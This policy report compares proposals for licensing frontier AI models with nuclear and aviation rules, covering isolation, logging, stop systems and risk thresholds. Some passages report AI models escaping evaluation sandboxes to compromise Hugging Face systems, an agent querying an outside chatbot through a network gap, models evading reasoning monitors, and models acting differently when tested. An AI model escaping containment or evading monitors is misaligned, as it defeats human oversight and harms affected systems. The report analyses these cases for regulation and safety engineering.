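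The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Unless the bill passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

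### Proposals with power to refuse a release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress has not passed it.

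The Stop Rogue AI Act from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write and maintain standards for organizations that use AI agents, including several levels of security measures, according to Crowell & Moring. Those standards could be useful evidence in a license application, but they wouldn't settle whether a developer may release a new model, because they concern how an organization uses agents.

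Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to license AI companies and their riskiest products. Under her National AI Charter Act, a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in government testing facilities and receive federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't define "AI company", and that on November 28 it was still a framework with no bill introduced. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan, pointing out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms. Nuclear operators, however, can read most of those terms before they apply for a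 license.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay doesn't suggest any values for them.

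On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they favor measuring capability by perplexity, together with other evaluations.

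Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives a passage of *n* pieces an overall probability of *P*, its perplexity is *P* to the power −1/*n*, and a lower number means better prediction. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1/256. One company's software divides the passage into four pieces, which gives a perplexity of 4, and the other company's software divides it into eight, which gives 2. The models predict the passage equally well, but their scores differ by a factor of two. Scoring per character would remove this difference, although the companies would still need to agree on test passages that none of their models had seen in training.

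OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also measures only what a model can do, so a regulator would need separate evidence that the safeguards work.

The essay does not name a first threshold, someone to verify compliance or a penalty. Diario TI contrasts OpenAI's reliance on agreement among companies with Amodei's call for a law. The two essays do differ in this way, but Lehane had written in September that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

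| Law or proposal | Yardstick and who writes it | Power to stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer's framework | None | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer's framework, under duties set by law and the Code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; licensed verifiers propose the tests | Emergency orders only | In committee; Trahan reportedly rewriting it |
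| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Tests in a Department of Energy program | Testing required before release | Not passed |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Demonstration of safety in government facilities | Federal approval required for high-risk systems | Framework, no bill |
| Amodei's principles | Capability thresholds set by an agency | Regulators could block release, training or internal use | Essay |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Thresholds agreed by companies | No enforcer named | Essay |

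### Attempts to write common standards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to set up a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had made his own proposal in July.

Most of the details come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarizes that reporting, lists its planned work: guidelines for reporting incidents, qualifications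 for auditors, support for outside testing before release, and rules for companies' voluntary commitments. The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models.

SAFA is reportedly modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA has authority over brokers because the law requires most of them to join it and a federal agency approves its rules. SAFA would have neither mandatory membership nor federally approved rules. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House reportedly told them to find an industry consensus first. If SAFA launches, its standards will be voluntary unless a law or a regulator adopts them, as the NRC adopts editions of the ASME code.

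At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. They address areas including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The request does not cover general-purpose models, so developers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model may eventually have a detailed standard to meet for the tool, even though no such standard exists for the underlying model.

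### Whether to license before there are standards

People who want standards written before licensing begins worry that officials could block a product worth billions of dollars without any criteria for doing so. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes his view that Amodei discusses how to control AI but neglects how to control the officials. The usual remedy is written criteria, which help companies predict decisions and courts review them. Written criteria also make favoritism more visible, because officials have to waive a rule to make an exception. The Atomic Energy Commission had no such rule to waive when it approved the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts.

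Standards may come too late, as the General Design Criteria did for the first reactors. Rules written early can also be mistaken, as Anderljung and colleagues warned, and a committee that had never decided a real case would be especially likely to make such mistakes.

That is also the best argument for starting to license now. Individual decisions would show which evidence reviewers find persuasive and where they disagree, which is the information needed to write a code. The developer would have to make its case before release. An official can reject a weak application without a complete code. The advisers on the Fermi reactor could say that the evidence was insufficient even though they had no criteria for breeder reactors.

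But case-by-case licensing requires many skilled staff. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that a proposed mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

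The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released one model a month and a review took three months, the agency would have about 15 reviews open at any time. One release a month is a reasonable assumption, since Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks in October and November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. If missing the deadline meant approval, an understaffed agency would approve models it hadn't finished examining, and if it meant refusal, the agency would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. The agency could reduce the load by reviewing only models that are substantially more capable than those already approved, but it would need a measure of capability to identify them.

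*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, instead of setting requirements for each model that uses a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is an unreliable sign of danger, and a company's security, internal use of models and research practices affect many models at once. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds follow a similar logic.

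Company oversight deals well with harm that occurs before release. Lehane wants companies to notify affected organizations when a model breaches their security during development or evaluation, and a license to release the model would come too late to prevent such a breach. Amodei's call for outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, modeled on bank supervision, would serve the same purpose. But a well-run company can still build a model that it should not release, so company oversight has to be combined with a decision on the model itself.

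Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would leave safety to each firm. This has some merit, because the developer knows its model best and can act within hours, and a mistaken rule would affect only that firm. Companies have also slowed training without a law requiring it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

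Both companies, however, say voluntary restraint is not enough. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei argues that one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. For risks that fall mainly on outsiders, voluntary restraint seems to be the weakest option, because the company that gains from a release alone decides whether the danger is acceptable.

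Of these choices, the nuclear record best supports licensing a few models case by case and drafting standards from the results. It also suggests that the licensing agency should publish its advisers' findings and have no stake in the project's success. The Atomic Energy Commission met neither condition in the Fermi case.

### Who should write the standards

Le Pogam also argues that rules written for companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies shut out their rivals. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it exempts smaller firms. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covers only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

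That is mostly true of start-ups, but not of a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Suppose a compliance audit costs $10 million a year. A company that has just reached the middle tier, after spending $1 billion over three years, would pay about 3 percent of its yearly development budget, while one that spends $10 billion a year would pay 0.1 percent. Three percent is unlikely to stop a well-funded rival, but it is a real cost.

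A standard's requirements could exclude more companies than the cost of an audit would. For example, a rule might require developers to monitor every use of a model and be able to withdraw it. A company that runs its model on its own servers could manage this, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download could not comply, whatever its budget. Such a rule might still be justified, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. But a committee of companies that keep their models private would also have a commercial reason to adopt it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason the committee had acted on.

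Excluding the developers would also be a problem, because they have the most experience of how these models behave in training and which safeguards fail. Some members of the SAFA working group reportedly think that CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Companies are also reluctant to share what they know. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to an earlier draft of the federal legislation, arguing that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

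Nuclear and aviation regulators have long relied on rules from committees with industry members, such as the ASME code and the DO-178 software guideline. The regulators still decided whether to accept them. When the FAA revised section 25.1309, Garmin had to make its objection in public, and the agency published its reasons for accepting part of it.

The FRONTIER Act would put the Under Secretary's regulations through a similar public notice-and-comment process, giving rivals and independent researchers a chance to object. A private body could also invite comments, but it would not have to answer them. The verifiers' own benchmarks would be harder to challenge, because they would appear in license applications to the Under Secretary and the bill does not explicitly require them to be published.

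## Trying to write design criteria for a model

Some requirements in the nuclear and aviation codes have little to do with the physical details of reactors or aircraft. Between them, the two codes require records of how engineers produced a design, safety functions that still work after a single failure, and safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason. They also require equipment that inspectors can examine and systems that enter a safe state when something breaks.

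These five ideas are good candidates for frontier model design criteria because a regulator can apply them without knowing failure rates. Sorensen points out that the General Design Criteria presumed that redundancy and diversity would make safety systems more reliable.

The table below turns each idea into a requirement that an inspector could try to check. The wordings are illustrative, and no law or standard contains them.

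| Original idea | Illustrative wording for a frontier model | Evidence of compliance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality records | "The developer shall keep an unalterable record of the data, code, settings and approvals behind each released version, and shall repeat its safety tests after any significant change." | An inspector picks a version and traces it back through the records | A rule for deciding which changes are significant |
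| Tolerance of a single failure | "With any one safeguard switched off, the others shall still stop every attempt on the regulator's list of misuse and escape attempts." | Test results with each safeguard disabled in turn | An agreed list of attempts |
| Independence of safeguards | "Two safeguards shall count as separate only if attempts that defeat one rarely defeat the other." | A map of shared models, data and services, and tests of each safeguard on attempts that beat the other | A limit for "rarely" |
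| Inspectability | "Outside reviewers shall be able to run the released version, read its logs and check whether monitoring catches planted violations." | The reviewers' own results | Standards for outside access, and a way to confirm that a model's written reasoning matches what it does |
| Safe state after failure | "If the monitoring or stopping system fails, the model shall cease all output within 60 seconds." | Unannounced drills in which inspectors disconnect each system | A safe state for copies outside the developer's control and for tasks that are dangerous to abandon |

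Engineers cannot divide a trained model into parts that fail separately, so the single-failure wording applies to the safeguards around the model. Designers assume that a user or the model attempts something harmful, much as reactor designers assume that a pipe breaks. They also assume that one safeguard fails, and the remaining safeguards must still prevent harm. The regulator therefore doesn't have to estimate how often the model will misbehave, but someone still has to decide which attempts to assume.

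The safe-state wording follows Criterion 23, which requires a reactor's protection system to go to a safe condition if it loses power or becomes disconnected. A developer can usually stop a model by refusing to run it. But a model that stops halfway through an update to a hospital's computers may leave them unusable, and the developer cannot stop a copy that someone has downloaded.

### OpenAI's four layers

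OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, is in effect a developer's working list of design measures. It describes four layers of protection. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for abnormal behavior so that staff or automated systems can intervene. If one layer fails, another is supposed to prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm.

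The company relies on different layers at different stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model for real work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. From then on, including after public release, it relies more on alignment and on classifiers, programs that sort requests or actions into safe and dangerous. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

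A licensing agency's inspectors can test a sandbox fairly directly, but the sandbox matters most before anyone outside the company uses the model. A license for public release would depend much more on alignment, which is the hardest layer to check.

OpenAI also conducts the review itself. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The list is useful to a regulator mainly because it shows which measures a leading developer considers practical.

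### Requirements a regulator could write now

Network isolation is the clearest candidate for a design criterion. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three nested barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. A criterion for isolation therefore has to require the developer to demonstrate that the barriers work, because a diagram would only show what the developer assumes about them.

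The demonstration also has to become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a way around a sandbox restriction after an hour of trying, where earlier models had given up. A rule that listed particular attacks would soon be out of date, but a rule could instead require the developer to have its strongest available models attack the barriers, with nothing of value at risk, and to fix any weaknesses they find. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI already runs ongoing tests of this kind.

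A regulator could require that logs be stored where nobody can edit them. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended this for records of agents' activity and suggested accounts that allow data to be written only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An inspector could test the storage by trying to alter a record.

Incident response can have time limits. In August 2026, OpenAI said staff should pause an activity when monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers training and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

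An event the following month shows why a numerical limit is useful. On September 20, an agent in a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the work stopped two and a half hours after that. The decision to stop appears to have taken far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set. An inspector with access to the logs could have found the delay without any theory of why the model sent the questions.

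OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room that can stop the model's output in any research job. Each job has an identification number, and the central software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the researcher having included a stop function. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that the software refuses every request if Control Room becomes unavailable. That refusal is close to the safe state that Criterion 23 requires. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job, so a criterion would also need to limit how long that decision can take.

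Security rules could also cover model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They might limit who can copy the files and require two people to approve any transfer. Inspectors could test the rules by asking a team to try to steal a dummy file of the same size. Rules for change records could require the developer to list which version each group of users receives and that version's test results.

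These requirements concern the developer's systems more than how a particular model works, so most should remain useful for the next model. This partly addresses Anderljung and colleagues' warning about premature rules.

Access for outside assessors is less settled. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four research organizations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. One assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements and that no standards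 exist for them. A regulator could write a basic standard fairly quickly by naming the records, systems and staff that assessors may have access to.

### Two safeguards with one weakness

Independence is harder to codify, and mistakes about it are expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful request has to get past two safeguards, and that each wrongly lets through 1 request in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one request in a million:

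0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a weakness they share, so that both fail together on those requests. The remaining nine-tenths are independent. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00010081,

or about 1 in 10,000. Out of 10 million harmful requests, roughly 1,000 would succeed instead of 10.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared failures would pass through it too. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the figure to about 1 in 90,000. Engineers who analyze reactor systems make the same kind of estimate and call the shared portion the beta factor.

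To find a problem of this size, testers could collect 100 requests that beat the first safeguard and try them on the second, rather than send millions of requests through both. If the safeguards were independent, the second would probably stop all 100, since the expected number getting through is 0.1. If they shared a tenth of their failures, about 10 would get through. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting the 100 requests would take about 100,000 attempts, which is reasonable for automated testing.

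The calculation treats requests as random, but someone who finds a method that defeats both safeguards will use it again and pass it on, so the average can be much too optimistic. The test on collected failures is still worth running because it identifies the methods the developer most needs to block.

Safeguards built from similar models are likely to share failures. Developers often train models on much of the same text, and a company may adapt both its main model and its monitor from one earlier model. If the training data contained few examples of some unusual language or code, both may misread it. Different models may also fail together if they depend on the same evidence. For example, two monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts may both miss a problem if that reasoning is misleading. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra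 evades this sort of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of benchmark results, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study used exam questions and a résumé-screening task, so it doesn't give a beta factor for safety monitors, but it suggests that a second monitor bought from another company may provide less diversity than the developer expects.

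The order in which safeguards operate also matters. In the monitoring system that Help Net Security describes, classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass possible concerns to automated investigators. The investigators can dismiss false alarms, but if they look only at what the classifiers flag, they cannot catch anything the classifiers miss. In that case, a regulator should not count the two as backups for each other.

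A safeguard of a different kind, such as a network barrier, is more likely to be independent of a classifier. The barrier doesn't read the model's output, so wording that gets past the classifier has no effect on it. But one stolen administrator password might disable both. Under a rule like the FAA's on common causes, an AI developer that couldn't show its safeguards were independent would have to count them as a single safeguard.

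### The model's own behavior

The most important requirement would be that a model not pursue goals its developer did not intend. No one can yet write this requirement in a form an inspector could check. Developers write down some of what they intend, and tests can find violations of particular rules, but those rules don't cover everything a general-purpose model might do.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company cannot test a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies. It keeps sets of tests for known failures, such as ignoring a denial of permission or hiding an obstacle from the user. It also monitors real use and uses AI agents to try to provoke bad behavior. These methods can reveal misbehavior but cannot rule it out.

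A model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. They were less useful for predicting how often a given model would misbehave. A regulator could therefore use them to check whether a new model is worse than the last one, but should be wary of a fixed passing score.

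Long tasks add another difficulty. In July, OpenAI described a model whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Existing tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences before restoring limited use. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

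A regulator can codify procedures for handling this uncertainty. It could require developers to run particular tests, compare the results with behavior in real use, investigate differences and pause access when serious new failures appear. This would resemble development assurance for aircraft software, but without detailed requirements to check the model against. An AI developer could therefore follow every step and still not know whether its model has the property that matters most.

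### Machine learning in aircraft

The closest attempt to write rules for systems that learn from data is in aviation. SAE International, an engineering standards organization, and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examined why existing standards could not be used reliably for AI.

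The committee's main standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers how developers should build and check aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. The committee intends it to support certification. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), a draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The date then slipped, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026. The standard has taken about seven years, with experienced manufacturers and regulators taking part.

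In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA also published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026.

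In a September paper, EASA (2026) says it expects applicants to define the system's intended function and the conditions in which it will operate, which EASA calls the declared operational domain. Applicants then have to show that the system works safely within that domain. Engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behavior fully in written requirements, so the evidence also covers how they selected, labeled and protected the data. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification.

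One invented example is a system that finds runways in camera images and helps pilots line up for landing. The manufacturer declares that it works within five kilometers of the runway, in three kinds of weather and four lighting conditions, and on two types of surface. At 5,000 images for each of the 24 combinations of weather, lighting and surface, the manufacturer would need 120,000 images, which is a large but manageable number. The system can also output only a runway's position or a report that it found none. If the camera detects conditions outside the declared ones, the system can switch off and leave the landing to the pilot.

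The manufacturer can also freeze the trained model before certification. Every airplane then carries the version that the regulator reviewed, and any change requires a decision about which tests to repeat. Real images will still contain things nobody anticipated, so testing 24 combinations cannot guarantee safety. But the reviewer can see which conditions the evidence covers and ask for more where there is too little.

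A general-purpose model has no comparable list of conditions, and its users can connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. Even if the developer never changes the weights, a new tool or a long set of instructions can change what the model does. Freezing the model would therefore keep less of the evidence valid than freezing a runway detector does.

The joint committee plans a separate paper, due in June 2027, on the gaps between its standard and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Developers use this method extensively on frontier models. EASA lists large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a September 2026 conference. Neither effort therefore offers a ready-made code for these models.

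The aviation approach could transfer better if a regulator licensed a model for a limited purpose. A model that only checks software inside a closed network has a narrower domain than a public chatbot, and people can independently test much of its output. The developer would still have to show that users couldn't easily get around the limits. This is usually a smaller problem for an aircraft component, because its users rarely try to make it do something else.

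### Whether partial criteria are worth having

A regulator could soon write criteria for isolation, logging and stopping systems, but would have to rely on argument to judge the model's own behavior. It might then license models based only on what is easy to check. Suppose one developer meets every security requirement but has a model that often misleads users, while another has a better-behaved model but takes 40 minutes to respond to alarms when the limit is 30. A regulator that looked only at the criteria would license the first model and refuse the second.

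Companies would also have reason to spend money on the items that inspectors count. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. If a rule required only that monitoring exist, a developer could comply with a cheaper system that caught less. Inspectors could make this harder by planting violations and measuring how many the system detects, but they would be testing only for the kinds of violation they had thought to plant.

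Still, checkable failures have occurred. Isolation has failed, and staff have taken hours to stop a job after an alarm. A developer that cannot keep accurate logs or stop its own model would also struggle to make convincing claims about alignment. Written requirements would let officials reject that developer's application quickly and spend their time on harder questions. OpenAI itself urges governments to establish consensus safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is working on a framework to codify its own practices, but acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

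For those reasons, partial criteria seem worth having, provided that meeting them is necessary but never sufficient for a license. In the example, the second developer could improve its response time within weeks. The first developer would still have to explain why a model that misleads people is safe enough to release, and could not cite its good security record as the answer.

The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations provides adequate protection. An AI regulator with a few rules on security and record-keeping would have no operating record to support such a presumption, so it should say in the license which risks the criteria cover and which it has accepted based on the developer's argument.

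## Setting an acceptance limit and showing that it is met

A regulator who cannot write design criteria for a model's behavior could state the result the model must achieve and leave the method to the developer. The regulator would still need an acceptance limit, and the developer would need a way to show that the model stays within it.

### What kind of limit

A numerical risk limit sets how likely a given harm may be. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) gives the US figures for reactors as a chance below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and below one in a million for a large radioactive release. Britain uses two limits, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two,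 the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would be disproportionately expensive.

For AI, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10 percent limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit applies to the harm itself, so a developer can meet it with a less capable model, better safeguards or a restricted release.

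The regulator also has to decide whose risk to limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, to distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many. Suppose a technology exposes each of 300 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The expected toll is 300 deaths a year, which could come from 300 separate accidents or from a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 300,000. A limit on individual risk would treat these two cases alike, although frontier AI laws are mostly about the second.

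Nobody knows how to show that a frontier AI model meets a numerical limit. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the published wording of three companies' thresholds in July 2026.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Lower biological threshold |
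|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add harm on the same scale |
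| Anthropic | None | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |

One advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can test for it before release. It can also work when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its biological threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. But words like "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the company's judgment. Anthropic has said it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its own lower biological threshold.

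A threshold can be more exact if it is a test score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set one at 41.3 percent for troubleshooting laboratory procedures, based on the average performance of human experts on two benchmarks. An auditor can check whether a model reaches such a score, but can't tell from the score how many more attacks to expect from that model.

The remaining option is to compare the new model with an existing level of risk, as in the FAA's "equivalent level of safety". The developer then only has to show a difference, which is often easier than measuring an absolute risk. The result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several in use, including human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If each new model is allowed 10 percent more risk than the last one, eight releases could more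 than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1) even though each release met the limit. OpenAI avoids this drift by using 2021 as a fixed baseline, but it gets harder each year to find out what people could do without newer tools.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) drew on other industries to propose limits on risk itself. Anterola and colleagues follow its approach of using risk estimates to set capability thresholds rather than to decide each release directly. This seems the most workable combination, since developers test for capabilities and the risk estimate gives a reason for choosing one threshold over another. But the problem of measuring risk remains unsolved and now arises earlier, when the thresholds are set.

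### How many clean trials a limit requires

Suppose the regulator limits how often a model may do something dangerous, and the developer runs *n* trials without seeing it happen. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

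The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure rate above this bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The trials also have to resemble real use.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failures observed | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per run | 0 | About 30,000 runs |
| 1 in 10,000 per run | 1 | About 47,000 runs |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 0 | About 3 billion hours |

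A single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half, because the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*. The developer has to fix the number of trials in advance, since a developer who can stop whenever the results look good will eventually get a good result by luck. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

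Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

For a widely used model, even the 30,000 clean runs provide little reassurance. At a million runs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 dangerous events a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To show that the rate is at most one event a year at that volume, the developer would need about 1.1 billion clean runs.

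The same arithmetic limits capability tests, where a "failure" is a success at something dangerous. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network is distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials (95 percent interval roughly 3 to 56 percent), and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 (about 26 to 88 percent). The intervals overlap so much that ten trials are not enough to rank the two models with confidence.

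No successes in ten trials would be even weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would produce that result about once in 18 attempts. A model with a 5 percent success rate would fail to set off the trigger 60 percent of the time with ten trials, but less than 1 percent of the time with 100. The regulator would also have to set how much computing power each trial may use, since models did better with larger budgets and the gains showed no sign of leveling off.

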